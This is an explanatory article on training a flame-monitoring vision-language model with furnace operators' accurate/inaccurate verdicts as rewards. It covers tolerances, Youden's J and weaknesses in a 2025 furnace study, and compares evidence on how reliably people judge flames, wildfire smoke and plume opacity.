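# Operator Feedback as a Reward Signal: How Reliably People Judge Machine Predictions in Real-Time Flame Monitoring

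## What is an operator's verdict, and how does it become a reward?

Operator feedback trains industrial software on the judgement of the people who use it. A model makes a prediction about a running process, the operator on watch says whether it is right, and the model learns from the answer. The method is a form of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains models on rewards derived from people's judgements. RLHF is best known from chatbots such as ChatGPT, but researchers first tried it on control problems and video games, and it has since spread to factories. *Human-Centricity in Industry 5.0* (2026), a survey of how people and machines share work in manufacturing, describes operators who train and refine diagnostic models by repeatedly giving feedback as they use them.

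Furnace operators have long judged combustion by eye, comparing the flame with photographs of flames at known oxygen levels. A camera and a model can make the same comparison continuously and estimate the oxygen level. *Flame analysis and combustion estimation using large language and vision assistant* (Martínez, Rendón and Penagos, 2025) describes such a system for furnaces that make activated carbon. The model receives a reward of +1 or -1 depending on the operator's verdict on its estimate.

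### One turn of the cycle

Suppose the camera delivers a frame and the model estimates 6.4 percent oxygen. A screen shows the operator the flame and the number. The operator gives a verdict by pressing one of two buttons, "accurate" or "inaccurate". Software converts the verdict into a reward, +1 for "accurate" and -1 for "inaccurate". A learning algorithm then adjusts the model's parameters so that, for similar images, estimates that received +1 become more likely and those that received -1 less likely. The process repeats with the next frame.

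Converting a button press into a number is mostly trivial, but Metz, Lindner and colleagues (2024) point out in *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* that it requires deciding both what value to give the press and which piece of behaviour it refers to. The second decision can go wrong on live video. If the flame changes before the operator presses the button, the software may assign the verdict to a frame other than the one the operator judged.

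The reward scheme also needs a rule for missing verdicts. A system can prompt operators for a verdict on every prediction it selects, or it can let them volunteer verdicts. If verdicts are voluntary, a missing one might mean that the operator agreed or was busy. Metz and colleagues advise designers to weigh volunteered feedback differently from requested feedback, since people tend to volunteer it when a result strikes them as very good or very bad.

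### Reinforcement learning in outline

Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and error, using a score called a reward. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the example of a thermostat that has to learn to hold a room at 70°F. At each moment, it observes the temperature and turns the heater on or off. It receives a reward of +1 when the room is within 2 degrees of the target and 0 otherwise. Its policy is the rule it uses to choose an action from what it observes. At first the policy is random and the temperature swings wildly, but over many trials the policy shifts toward the choices that led to more reward.

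In flame monitoring, the model is the policy. Its input is a frame instead of the room temperature, and it assigns a probability to each estimate it might give. A heater changes the room, but an estimate doesn't change the fire unless somebody acts on it, so the problem reduces to one frame, one estimate and one reward. (Specialists call this single-step form a bandit problem, and chatbot training usually has the same form.) The more important difference from the thermostat here is that the reward comes from a person instead of a thermometer.

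Chatbot developers usually train a separate model to turn people's preferences into rewards. In the standard method Lambert describes, they first teach a language model to follow instructions, then collect people's preferences and fit a "reward model" that imitates them, and finally train the language model to score well with the reward model. The flame cycle is shorter because the operator's verdict is itself the reward. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) distinguishes critiques, which reach the learner indirectly and with a delay, from rewards supplied directly and without delay. An operator's button press is a critique in form, but it is used as a direct reward.

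Martínez and colleagues name proximal policy optimization (PPO) as a suitable algorithm for the last step of the cycle. PPO raises the probability of outputs that scored better than expected and lowers the probability of those that scored worse. Once the ratio of an output's new probability to its old one has moved a set distance in the desired direction, that output stops contributing to the update. This limits how much one batch of verdicts can change the model. However, PPO takes the reward as given and cannot detect an operator's mistakes.

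### Verdicts, preferences, corrections and demonstrations

A verdict is only one kind of feedback an operator could give. In the terms of Metz and colleagues, it is evaluative (it grades and does not instruct), absolute (it concerns one output on its own) and binary. In the earlier example of a frame with an estimate of 6.4 percent, an operator giving a preference would see two estimates, say 6.4 and 5.1, and choose the closer one. To give a correction, the operator would replace 6.4 with a better figure. To give a demonstration, the operator would see the frame alone and write down the oxygen level. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) likewise distinguishes corrections, which improve on something the model has done, from demonstrations, which are independent of it.

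These kinds of feedback carry different amounts of information. "Inaccurate" does not show whether 6.4 is too high or too low, or by how much. The algorithm has to find the direction by trying other estimates on similar frames and collecting more verdicts. A single correction gives both direction and size. A preference shows only which of the two options on the screen the operator thinks is better, and that option may still be bad. Lambert notes that in chatbot data, too, the chosen answer is often just better than the rejected one.

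The usual argument for verdicts is that they are easy to give. *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (2021) adds that people can often recognise good behaviour in tasks too difficult for them to demonstrate. Anyone can see that a robot has dropped a cup, but it is less clear that the argument applies to flames. To judge a prediction of "6.4 percent", an operator needs some idea of the oxygen level, which is most of what a correction would require. A verdict saves the operator from typing a number, and perhaps from estimating it as precisely.

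Systems can also combine these signals. In the robot-training method *EvoHIL* (2026), an operator can demonstrate a movement, correct one, or confirm that the task is complete, and the software sends each signal to a different part of the learning process. The confirmations update only the reward model. However, a person can usually see whether a robot has finished a job but cannot see oxygen.

### The furnace, the instrument and the operator's belief

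Three quantities are easy to confuse in such a system: the true oxygen level in the furnace, the reference measurement from an instrument or laboratory, and the level the operator believes is correct. The operator's verdict depends directly only on that belief.

Suppose the true level is 6.0 percent, a sensor reads 6.3, and the operator, misled by a dull-looking flame, believes the level is about 4. The model estimates 6.1 and the operator rejects it. On a similar frame, the model estimates 4.2 and the operator approves. The model loses a point for a nearly perfect estimate and gains one for an estimate that is badly wrong. Enough verdicts like these would teach the model to reproduce the operator's mistake.

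A reference measurement is the obvious check on this, but it also contains error. According to the standard guide, *Evaluation of measurement data* (2012) from OIML, the intergovernmental body for legal metrology, nobody can observe the true value directly, and a measured value differs from it by an unknown error. Part of that error is calibration drift. Under the US Environmental Protection Agency's *Performance Specification 3* (2019), an oxygen monitor at an industrial site may drift by up to 0.5 percent oxygen from the known value of a reference gas and still comply.

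The same gap appears wherever the reward comes from something other than the truth. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of the automatic checkers that grade language models' answers, separates the reward the designer intends from the reward the checker emits. In the flame cycle, the designer intends to reward estimates close to the true oxygen level, but the system rewards estimates that an operator finds believable.

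### Why "accurate" needs a tolerance

Oxygen varies continuously, and no estimate will match it to the last decimal. A prediction can only be accurate to within some margin. That margin is the tolerance, the largest error at which a prediction still counts as accurate:

accurate, if |predicted value − true value| ≤ tolerance; otherwise inaccurate.

If the true level is 6.0 percent, the estimate of 6.4 is off by 0.4. That is accurate under a tolerance of 0.5 but inaccurate under a tolerance of 0.25, so changing only the tolerance flips the reward from +1 to -1. Lambert's thermostat has a built-in tolerance of 2 degrees on either side of the target. A preference between two estimates needs no tolerance, because the operator only has to pick the closer one.

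Measurement specialists call the equivalent limit on an instrument its "maximum permissible error". Calculation alone cannot set this limit. OIML's guide describes the choice of tolerance limits as a matter of "business or policy decisions", which depend on the consequences of a deviation. Under EPA's rule for oxygen monitors, a monitor passes if its error is no more than 20 percent of the average reference value, or if its average differs from the reference average by no more than 1.0 percent oxygen. At an average of 3 percent oxygen, the 20 percent rule allows an error of 0.6 points, so the alternative is looser. At 10 percent oxygen, the 20 percent rule is looser because it allows 2.0 points. This test is an example of a stated tolerance, but a plant could not simply copy it for single frames because EPA applies it to a series of paired readings.

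Martínez and colleagues give a reward of +1 for an "accurate" prediction, but where they define the reward, they don't specify how close a prediction must be to count as accurate. Each operator therefore has to choose their own tolerance. Two operators who agree exactly about the fire can give opposite verdicts on 6.4 percent without either being mistaken.

A tolerance also has to be wide enough for the reference measurement to test it. If the plant counts predictions within 0.5 points as accurate, but its sensor may also be off by 0.5 points, the sensor cannot show whether many borderline predictions are accurate. OIML's guide notes more generally that wrong decisions are most likely for values near the limit.

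### Scoring the verdicts

Once there is a tolerance, every verdict falls into one of four cells. For example, if 80 of 100 predictions are accurate, an operator might approve 72 of those and 6 of the 20 inaccurate ones. The cell names come from OIML's guide, which uses them for inspection decisions.

| | Prediction is accurate | Prediction is inaccurate | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator says "accurate" | 72 (valid acceptance) | 6 (false acceptance) | 78 |
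| Operator says "inaccurate" | 8 (false rejection) | 14 (valid rejection) | 22 |
| Total | 80 | 20 | 100 |

Three numbers summarise the table. The true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of accurate predictions that the operator calls accurate. The false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of inaccurate predictions that the operator calls accurate. Youden's J is the TPR minus the FPR.

- TPR = 72 / 80 = 0.90
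- FPR = 6 / 20 = 0.30
- J = 0.90 − 0.30 = 0.60

J is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose verdicts carry no information. It is negative for a judge whose verdicts mislead, such as the operator who mistook 6 percent oxygen for 4 percent and approved the wrong estimates.

The share of correct verdicts is a poorer guide, because it can be high even for someone who ignores the predictions. This operator is right 86 times out of 100, but a colleague who presses "accurate" every time without looking is right 80 times out of 100, because 80 of the predictions are accurate. Both of the colleague's rates are 1, so J is 0.

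J is also half the difference in average reward between accurate and inaccurate predictions. This operator gives an accurate prediction +1 nine times in ten and -1 otherwise, for an average of +0.80. An inaccurate prediction gets +1 three times in ten and -1 otherwise, for an average of -0.40. The difference is 1.20, compared with 2 for a perfect judge. If the difference were zero, accuracy would not raise the average reward. For this reason, *Rate or Fate?* (2026), a mathematical study of noisy rewards, finds that J determines how strongly and in which direction a model learns.

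For comparison, OIML's guide gives the example of an electronics supplier who tests resistors with a fast ohmmeter. Of every 100 resistors, 90 meet the specification, and the test accepts 83 of those and about 1 of the 10 that don't. That gives a TPR of 0.92, an FPR of roughly 0.10 and a J of about 0.8. The supplier had set the acceptance limits slightly inside the tolerance to ship fewer bad resistors, even though that meant scrapping more good ones. Operators can likewise lower both their TPR and their FPR by being strict. J weights the two rates equally, so a plant where a missed error is far more dangerous than a false alarm should look at them separately.

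The same TPR and FPR can produce very different sets of verdicts, depending on how often the model is accurate. Suppose the model improves until 950 of every 1,000 predictions are accurate, while the operator's TPR and FPR stay at 0.90 and 0.30. The operator now rejects 95 accurate predictions and 35 inaccurate ones, so nearly three-quarters of the "inaccurate" verdicts are mistaken, compared with 8 out of 22 in the original table.

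In practice the rates are unlikely to stay constant. An estimate off by five points is easier to catch than one off by one, and a model makes fewer large errors as it improves. A measured J therefore describes one operator, working to one tolerance, on the errors the model was making at the time.

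## What did the furnace study that rewarded a model with operator feedback show?

Martínez and colleagues tested their system on a working carbonization furnace, using an oxygen sensor for reference measurements. The model's average error fell from 0.85 to 0.45 after it learned from operator feedback. This is a large improvement, but the study gives little evidence that the operators' verdicts caused it, because the researchers don't report how often the verdicts were right or how much the model would have improved with the same amount of training on something else.

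### Oxygen and the reference pictures

Activated carbon is a porous material used in filters. Manufacturers make it from plant matter in two heating stages. In the first, carbonization, heat breaks the material down without air and leaves mostly carbon. In the second, activation, a hot gas reacts with the carbon and opens its pores. Oxygen can do this, but too much of it burns the product away. In *Combustion Quality Estimation in Carbonization Furnace Using Flame Similarity Measure* (2016), Martínez, Rendón and Guevara count the oxygen level among the most sensitive variables in both stages and say it is hard to measure because of how these furnaces work.

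This is why operators rely on reference photographs. The 2016 system automated the comparison by calculating how similar the live flame was to each photograph. It copied the operators' procedure but did not learn from their judgments.

Another paper on the same sensor, Martínez Sarmiento, Hernández Suárez and Acero Soto's *Segmentación de imagen por color basado en Quorum Sensing* (2016), describes pictures of four reference flames, labelled 0, 40, 80 and 100 percent oxygen. These percentages encode how much air the burner feeds into the furnace. They can't be concentrations of oxygen in the gas, since air is only about 21 percent oxygen. "Oxygen level" has not always meant the same quantity in this line of work, which makes the 2025 results harder to interpret.

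### Training the model

The 2025 system uses LLaVA (Large Language and Vision Assistant), a model that takes images and text as input and answers in text. Martínez and colleagues first collected flame images at known oxygen levels and labelled each with its level. They resized the images, evened out brightness and contrast, and added rotated, flipped and rescaled copies to make the model less sensitive to such changes. Evening out the brightness may have removed useful information, because the authors name the flame's intensity as a clue to the oxygen level.

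They then trained the model by gradient descent, which repeatedly changes the parameters by a small step in the direction that reduces the error:

θ(t+1) = θ(t) − η ∇L(θ(t))

Here θ stands for the model's parameters, L for the loss (a measure of its error) and η for the step size. This stage does not use the operators' verdicts.

The feedback stage then repeats the cycle of prediction, verdict, reward and update on live images. The published algorithm has no stopping point and does not check an updated model against the sensor before the model makes new predictions.

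It is also unclear how the reward changes the model. The paper mentions PPO only as an example of a suitable algorithm. Its discussion of the impact of human feedback repeats the gradient-descent formula from the initial training, which contains no reward. This description doesn't give another team enough information to reproduce the feedback stage.

### Comparing flames by histogram

To compare a live flame with a reference picture, the system uses histograms. A histogram divides the range of pixel intensities into bins and records how many pixels fall into each. The authors tried four ways of comparing two histograms. Correlation measures whether they rise and fall together, chi-squared adds up the squared differences between bins (each divided by the bin's height in the first histogram), and intersection adds up the smaller of the two heights in each bin. The authors chose the fourth,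 the Bhattacharyya distance:

d(H₁, H₂) = √[ 1 − (1 / √(H̄₁ · H̄₂ · N²)) · Σ √(H₁(i) · H₂(i)) ]

H₁(i) and H₂(i) are the heights of bin i in the two histograms, H̄₁ and H̄₂ are the average heights, and N is the number of bins. The sum runs over all bins. The fraction in front of it corrects for the size of the images. The distance is 0 if the histograms have the same shape and 1 if they don't overlap at all.

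In a simplified case with two bins, dark and bright, the live flame has 36 percent dark pixels and 64 percent bright ones. Reference picture A has 64 percent dark and 36 percent bright, and reference picture B is entirely dark. For A, the sum is 0.48 + 0.48 = 0.96, and the distance is √0.04 = 0.20. For B, the sum is 0.60 + 0 = 0.60, and the distance is √0.40, or about 0.63, so the live flame is closer to A.

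The authors say this measure was best at telling flame states apart, but they give no scores for the four candidates. Martínez Sarmiento and colleagues had picked it from the same four in 2016 because it produced the smallest classification error. A histogram doesn't record where pixels are in the image, so two flames with different shapes can have the same histogram.

The distances also have to be converted into an oxygen estimate. A system that chose the nearest of four reference pictures could give only four different answers. The 2025 paper does not explain how LLaVA combines these distances with the features it extracts from images to produce a number.

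### The error table

The authors compared three methods with the reference sensor:

| Error measure | Traditional method | LLaVA before feedback | LLaVA after feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAE | 1.25 | 0.85 | 0.45 |
| RMSE | 1.57 | 1.12 | 0.60 |
| MAPE | 10.5% | 7.3% | 3.2% |

The mean absolute error (MAE) is the average size of the error, regardless of direction. The root mean squared error (RMSE) squares the errors, averages them and takes the square root, so large errors count for more. For example, errors of 0.2, 0.2 and 1.4 have an MAE of 0.6 but an RMSE of about 0.82. The mean absolute percentage error (MAPE) expresses each error as a percentage of the true value before averaging.

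After the feedback stage, the MAE was 47 percent lower and the RMSE 46 percent lower. Since the two fell almost equally, the improvement probably came from more than eliminating a few very bad estimates.

The table gives no unit for the MAE and RMSE, which could be in percentage points of oxygen in the gas or points on the older air-feed scale. Dividing the MAE by the MAPE gives a rough typical true value of about 12 for the traditional method and the initial model, and 14 for the final model. These values would be plausible as percentages of oxygen in a gas.

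The jump from 12 to 14 is too large to come from rounding. It could arise on a single set of test frames if the final model's remaining errors were mostly at higher oxygen levels. Or the authors may have tested the final model on different frames, in which case its errors aren't directly comparable with the others. They don't report how many frames they used or whether they tested all three methods on the same ones.

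"Traditional method" is also ambiguous, because the paper uses similar terms for operators' visual inspection and for older image-comparison software. If it means operators here, their estimates were less accurate than those of the initial model they were supposed to correct. Their verdicts might still help, for instance if they recognised errors they could not have avoided themselves, but this would need evidence.

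### Missing information about the verdicts

Martínez and colleagues don't report how many operators took part or how many verdicts they gave. They also don't mention having two operators judge the same prediction, so there is no measure of how often operators agreed.

Without the tolerance, even the rewards are hard to reconstruct. If the initial model's errors followed a bell curve centred on zero, with the RMSE of 1.12 from the table, about 34 percent of its estimates would be within 0.5 of the sensor value and about 63 percent within 1.0. A perfect judge would then have given the model mostly -1 with a tolerance of 0.5, but mostly +1 with a tolerance of 1.0.

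Most surprisingly, the study did not check the operators' verdicts against the sensor's readings, even though it used those readings to score the model. If the authors had logged each verdict with the prediction and the reading at that moment, they could have counted valid and false acceptances and rejections, and calculated the operators' TPR, FPR and Youden's J. They offer their data on request, so this may still be possible if the data include the verdicts.

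The paper also doesn't state whether the operators could see the sensor reading. If they could, they might have compared it with the model's prediction without looking at the flame. Their verdicts would then be a less informative version of the sensor data and wouldn't show how well people judge flames.

According to the paper's ethics statements, the study "does not involve human participants", although operators' feedback is central to the method. The authors may have regarded giving feedback as part of the operators' normal work, or given it themselves. The wording may also be standard text, since the funding statement calls the project a "vision-based tracking system". The paper gives no information on who the operators were or how much experience they had.

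Vanhaeverbeke, Verstockt and Van Hoecke gave a fuller account of their data in *Flame monitoring and anomaly detection in steel reheating furnaces* (2025). They trained a flame monitor on labelled images instead of operators' verdicts. They report using 212 frames from 21 videos, 137 for training and 75 for validation, and say that experts from the plant reviewed the labels. No video had frames in both sets. Without this separation, a model can score well by memorising frames, because neighbouring frames look so alike.

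### Would the model have improved anyway?

The final model was trained using verdicts, but it also had more training than the initial model, probably on newer images from the furnace where it was tested. The extra training or the newer images might have reduced its errors even if the verdicts had been useless.

Gupta and Joshi report that one language model's score on a mathematics test rose by 29.1 points after training with correct rewards and by 21.4 points after training with random ones. Other models gained little from random rewards. A flame model might not gain from them, but only a test with random verdicts could show that.

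A fair comparison would train several copies of the initial model on the same frames, with the same number of updates, and change only what they learn from. One copy would learn from the operators' verdicts. The others would serve as controls:

| Control | What comparing it with the operator-trained copy would reveal |
|---|---|
| No further training | The combined effect of the verdicts and the extra training |
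| The same verdicts in shuffled order | Whether the verdicts carry useful information |
| Verdicts computed from the sensor with a stated tolerance | How much the operators' mistakes cost |
| The sensor values themselves | Whether verdicts are worth collecting where a sensor is available |

The researchers would then test every copy on the same frames from later days and repeat the training several times, because reinforcement learning results can vary between runs.

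Gerold, Brandner and Lucia (2026), in *Enhancing Control in Chemical Processes using Reinforcement from Human Feedback*, came closer to this design. They used a neural network to control the feed of a simulated reactor in which microorganisms produce penicillin. A process expert compared pairs of ten-minute clips of the reactor's behaviour and chose the better clip in each pair. The team trained a reward model on 2,133 preferences, some of which came from automatic rules that imitated the expert's choices.

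They then improved the same initial controller using the preference-based reward, a reward formula written by engineers, or a combination of the two. Each version got 25 training runs of equal length. The initial controller's average score, based mainly on penicillin concentration, was 96.36. The best run reached 106.83 with preferences, 108.85 with the formula and 110.05 with the combination. However, the second-best run with the combination scored 104.32, below the second-best with preferences (106.48), so the ranking of the three rewards is uncertain. Human preferences did about as well as the formula here, but the study had no control using random preferences, so it's unclear how much of the gain came from the expert's judgement.

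Clip length also mattered. With five-minute clips, the best controller scored 101.68 and never exceeded the safety limit on biomass. With twenty-minute clips, the best controller scored 111.53 but exceeded the limit 283 times across the test runs. The expert had often preferred longer clips with more biomass because they suggested faster production later. A flame operator's judgments might likewise depend on whether the screen shows a single frame or the last few minutes.

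### Similar systems in other plants

Other combustion systems learn without operator feedback. The Japanese company Kanadevia uses AI to predict combustion in waste incinerators several minutes ahead and adjust the controls. Its *Waste-to-Energy plants* lists furnace images and process data as the necessary inputs and does not mention operator feedback. Another vision-language model, described in *AI-Powered Flare Combustion Efficiency Estimation* (2026), learned from gas-analyser values.

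Operators' judgements are more common in systems that raise alarms. Vautier, Caron and colleagues (2026), in *From Benchmarks to Production*, describe a system at the French electricity company EDF that learns from past data what is normal and checks daily forecasts of power production for anomalies. It emails the most suspicious cases to a group of experts, who decide which ones to investigate. They review a short list once a day, which is easier than judging live predictions while running a furnace. *A Reinforcement Learning Engine with Reduced Action and State Space* (2024) describes a power-grid controller and a plan for its model to learn from operators' rejections of bad recommendations.

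*Open Challenges in Time Series Anomaly Detection* (2025) notes that people who give feedback on alarms label the false alarms they receive but not the faults that the system missed. A furnace system would have the same problem if it asked operators to judge only unusual predictions. It could avoid this by also asking about a random sample of all its predictions.

Another difficulty is that operators may not mark a fault until they can see its effects, so a detector that notices the fault earlier appears to have raised a false alarm, according to *Model-Free Unsupervised Anomaly Detection Framework in Multivariate Time-Series of Industrial Dynamical Systems* (2024). A flame model that detected a change in oxygen before the operator could see it might therefore receive a reward of -1 for a correct prediction.

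Some systems let people correct the model directly. In *Training-Free Human-in-the-Loop Anomaly Detection via Memory Bank Correction* (2026), quality engineers fix specific errors in an inspection model by editing its stored examples of normal products, without retraining it.

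## Can operators tell from a flame image whether a prediction is right?

Operators can probably spot a prediction that is far off, but there is little reason to think they can judge one that is off by one or two percentage points of oxygen. Nobody seems to have tested this directly by asking people to judge a model's predictions about a flame and checking their answers against an instrument. The closest evidence comes from people who labelled flame videos, searched landscapes for wildfire smoke or estimated the density of chimney smoke.

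### What a flame shows

The colour of a flame depends partly on its mixture of fuel and air. Burning gas produces short-lived molecular fragments that glow, some blue and some green, and the balance between them shifts with the mixture. In *Enhancing Accuracy of Flame Equivalence Ratio Measurements*, Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2024) mixed methane with air before it reached the burner and photographed the flames, which went from blue-green to reddish yellow as the share of fuel rose. In many furnaces fuel and air meet only inside the chamber, and glowing soot turns the flame orange. Compais, Arroyo and colleagues write in *Promoting the valorization of blast furnace gas in the steel industry* that the colour of these flames depends less on the mixture.

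Brightness mostly follows temperature. Compais and colleagues filmed a test furnace at a Spanish steelworks and found that the picture was brightest when fuel and oxygen were close to balance, and dimmer when there was too much oxygen or too little. An operator who goes by brightness alone could therefore correct the furnace in the wrong direction.

Shape and movement also provide information, since a flame that lifts away from its burner or briefly goes out is unstable. Movement can even make a flame visible, a cue that operators lose when they judge single frames. When Compais and colleagues burned a fuel that was 70 percent blast-furnace gas, people could hardly see the flames in still pictures but could pick them out on video because they changed shape and position.

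Many other things change a flame image without changing the oxygen level. Martínez and colleagues mention lighting, camera angle and the flame's movement as sources of error when operators compare a flame with reference pictures. Automatic exposure is another, because it lightens a dull flame. Compais and colleagues kept their camera settings fixed for this reason. At the same oxygen level, their images were brighter after eight hours of heating than after thirty minutes, so a reference photograph from a hot furnace could mislead an operator who is starting up a cold one.

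Dust and smoke can hide the flame. In *Gabor filter and eigen-flame image-based burning state recognition for sintering process*, Li, Mao and colleagues (2011) tested programs on images from a rotary kiln, a long turning furnace, at a Chinese aluminium company. Several of the programs began by tracing the outlines of the flame and the material in the kiln. The best of these matched kiln experts' labels on only 52 percent of images, which the researchers attributed to poor image quality. Their own program, which did not trace outlines, matched about 90 percent.

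### Software can measure what people may only notice

A flame image can contain enough information for a precise estimate even if nobody could make that estimate by eye. Zheng and colleagues used flame photographs to estimate the equivalence ratio, which compares the actual proportion of fuel to air with the proportion needed for complete combustion. The ratio is 1 when the two proportions match, lower with excess air and higher with excess fuel. Their photographs covered ten settings between 0.73 and 1.47. A formula based on the ratio of blue to green light had an average error of 0.0504, while a neural network that used the whole image had an average error of 0.0122, less than 2 percent of the range. Someone watching the same burner might notice the flame turning yellow, but would probably struggle to tell 1.10 from 1.15.

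Compais and colleagues studied a case closer to the furnace one, estimating oxygen in the exhaust gas. They ran their furnace at 0, 1 and 5 percent oxygen with three fuels, and at each whole percentage from 1 to 5 during warm-up. For each image, their software took ten measurements of brightness and texture and chose one of the available oxygen levels. It was right for at least about 97 percent of test images. The researchers write that the images may differ in ways the human eye cannot perceive, though they did not test whether people could tell them apart. They also found that images one percentage point of oxygen apart looked alike, and one point is a plausible tolerance for a system whose predictions operators judge as right or wrong.

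The 97 percent figure is probably too high. The researchers made one ten-minute video for each combination of fuel, heating state and oxygen level, so frames from the same video must have appeared in both the training and the test images. The software may have learned partly to recognise the recording, for example from how hot the furnace walls were that day. In most of the tests, it also chose between a few widely spaced levels, which is easier than estimating a continuous quantity. In a separate study, Zheng and colleagues used a small laboratory burner and kept the camera at a fixed distance.

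Even so, both studies suggest that software can detect differences that a person would miss. It can also use light outside human vision, as the model in *AI-Powered Flare Combustion Efficiency Estimation* did with thermal images. An operator who sees the same image as the model may still be unable to check its prediction.

### People who rated flames

In *Flame Stability Analysis of Flame Spray Pyrolysis by Artificial Intelligence* (2020), Pan, Libera and colleagues asked a panel to judge whether flames were stable. Flame spray pyrolysis makes nanoparticles by burning a fine spray of liquid, and an unstable flame can contaminate the product. The researchers describe a panel of 11 people, but the members they list add up to ten: two researchers with direct experience of the process, two professors, two graduate students and four undergraduates who had taken combustion courses. Each member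 watched 53 videos alone and rated each flame 2 (stable), 1 (uncertain) or 0 (unstable). The researchers let the panel decide where the boundaries between ratings lay. Most members said afterwards that they had watched for fluctuations at the front of the flame or at the point where it attaches to the nozzle.

The researchers treated the panel's average as the truth. For the final comparison they called a flame stable if its average was above 1.2 and unstable otherwise, which gave 38 stable videos and 15 unstable ones. They then tested three programs against these labels:

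| Program | Matched the panel | Unstable flames found | Stable flames called unstable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness rule | 86.8% | 73% | 7.9% |
| Clustering without labels | 73.6% | 40% | 13.2% |
| Object detector trained on labelled frames | 90.6% | 73% | 2.6% |

Pan and colleagues compare these results with random guessing, which matched the panel on about half the videos. A tougher comparison is a program that calls every flame stable, which would have matched the panel on 38 of 53 videos (72 percent), almost as many as the clustering program. The object detector's score is also hard to interpret, because the researchers labelled its training frames by eye and drew them from the same set of videos. Its agreement with the panel therefore partly reflects agreement between two groups of people looking at the same flames.

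It isn't clear who was right when a program and the panel disagreed. The programs analyzed the videos frame by frame, and Pan and colleagues suggest that they caught extinctions too brief for people to notice. If so, some of the disagreements counted as program errors were the panel's mistakes. But the researchers chose the brightness rule's thresholds by inspecting these same videos and had no independent record of the extinctions, so the study cannot show how accurate the panel was.

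The kiln study has the same limitation. Experts sorted 482 images into 203 of normal burning, 193 of under-burning and 86 of over-burning, and Li and colleagues treated these labels as correct. Their program matched 89.72 percent of the labels and a method based on a temperature sensor matched 81.34 percent, which shows only that the sensor disagreed with the experts more often. The experts may well have been better than the sensor, since dust and smoke disturbed its readings and the kiln's operators trusted the flame more. Comparing the labels with the plant's roughly hourly tests of product samples would have given some idea of how good the experts were, but the researchers don't report doing so.

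Both studies also gave people an easier task than judging predictions at the furnace. The panel and the kiln experts sorted flames into two or three broad states, without having to estimate a number or assess a prediction. Someone who can tell under-burning from normal burning might still be unable to tell whether a predicted oxygen level of 6.4 percent is within a percentage point of the true value.

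### People who looked for wildfire smoke

Wildfire cameras offer a better test because researchers can check later images to see whether there was a fire. In *FIgLib & SmokeyNet* (2021), three laboratory members experienced in classifying smoke images looked at one randomly chosen image from each of 62 fires, along with the frame before it. An expert had already gone through the full sequences, including later frames, to find the first frame with visible smoke.

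The three volunteers were right 78.5 percent of the time on average. When they reported smoke, they were right 93.5 percent of the time, but they found only 74.4 percent of the smoky images. Most of their misses came early in a fire, when the smoke was still faint or small. These figures imply that about 43 of the 62 images contained smoke and that the volunteers reported smoke in roughly 12 percent of the clear ones, which gives a Youden's J of about 0.6. That is a respectable score for people with two frames and no instrument, but it rests on very few clear images, and the volunteers were experienced and were taking a test.

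The model in the study, SmokeyNet, was right on 83.5 percent of its test images. Its detections contained real smoke 89.8 percent of the time, which made it somewhat less precise than the people. However, smoky images seem to have been more common in the people's sample, which raises precision, so the comparison is less favourable to them than it looks. The model's false-positive rate on clear images works out at about 9 percent. The difference from the people's 12 percent is too small to mean much, because it corresponds to less than one image.

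Time made the biggest difference. The expert who set the labels could watch the smoke grow, while the three volunteers had to decide at once. An operator judging live flames also has to decide at once.

Reviewing a detector's alarms afterwards doesn't always show whether they were right, either. In *Calibrated Alarm Thresholds for Compact Fire and Smoke Detectors* (2026), the researchers reviewed images that two detectors had wrongly flagged, according to the labels. Some were clear mistakes, such as fog in a forest, clouds over mountains and a warm lamp in a bedroom. But several alarms came from small spots near the horizon, and even with unlimited time, the researchers could not tell from the images whether these were distant smoke that the labellers had missed. They also questioned a label that marked a plume from a power plant's cooling towers as smoke. Operators make a similar judgement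 when they decide whether a prediction is right.

Emergency services face the same task on a large scale. California has nearly 1,300 cameras that help detect fires and send their locations to first responders, according to WSOC-TV's *AI technology helps firefighters detect wildfires before 911 calls* (2026). The station interviewed a fire-service specialist who receives the AI's notifications, but it did not report how well staff tell real alerts from false ones. *FIgLib & SmokeyNet* describes a 2019 field test of an earlier detector on 65 cameras, in which only 21 percent of notifications showed smoke from real fires, so anyone who confirmed every alert without looking would have been wrong about four times out of five.

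A reference image may help operators judge a prediction. *AI4Fire* (2026) tested six AI models on 112 frames with wildfire smoke and 112 without. The models found 51 to 64 percent of the smoke when given only the frame itself. They found 55 to 74 percent when also given an earlier frame from the same camera, but four of the six also raised more false alarms. People might benefit similarly, which would support the furnace operators' habit of keeping reference photographs at hand.

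### How US inspectors learn to read smoke

The best-documented case of people reading combustion by eye is a pollution test. Under EPA's *Method 9*, an observer estimates the opacity of the plume from a chimney, which is the percentage of light it blocks:

opacity = (1 − I / I₀) × 100

I₀ is the light that enters the plume and I is the light that leaves it. If 80 percent of the light gets through, the opacity is 20 percent. Inspectors once judged smoke with reference pictures, much like furnace operators. They compared it with a chart of black grids on a white background, which Maximilian Ringelmann developed in the late 1800s. EPA later replaced the chart's numbers with opacity, and it still lists Method 9 among its official test methods.

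Observers must pass a test to qualify. A smoke generator produces 25 black plumes and 25 white ones, each set in random order, while a meter in its stack measures the true opacity. The candidate estimates each plume's opacity to the nearest 5 percent. To pass, a candidate must be within 15 percentage points on every plume and have an average error of no more than 7.5 points for each colour. Anyone who fails has to repeat the whole run of 50. Observers must retake the test every six months.

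Candidates also get practice with feedback. EPA's *Method 9* handbook (1984) recommends that instructors first produce plumes and announce their opacity, then show four plumes for candidates to estimate and announce the correct values immediately. Most candidates should be ready for the test after a few such sets. Martínez and colleagues describe no comparable training of their operators against the oxygen sensor.

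In the field, the method requires observers to stand with the sun behind them and look across the plume, roughly at right angles to its direction. They read the densest part of the plume where no steam is visible. They glance at it every 15 seconds rather than watching continuously, and write down a value each time, for at least 24 readings. The result is the average of 24 readings, which take six minutes to collect.

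EPA supports the method with 769 sets of 25 readings, which researchers compared with measurements from a transmissometer, an instrument that measures how much light passes through the smoke. They collected 303 sets at smoke generators, 168 at a coal-fired power plant and 298 at a sulfuric acid plant. For black smoke, the observer's average was less than 7.5 points too high in every set and less than 5 points too high in 99 percent of them. For white smoke, it was less than 7.5 points too high in 99 percent of sets and less than 5 points too high in 95 percent.

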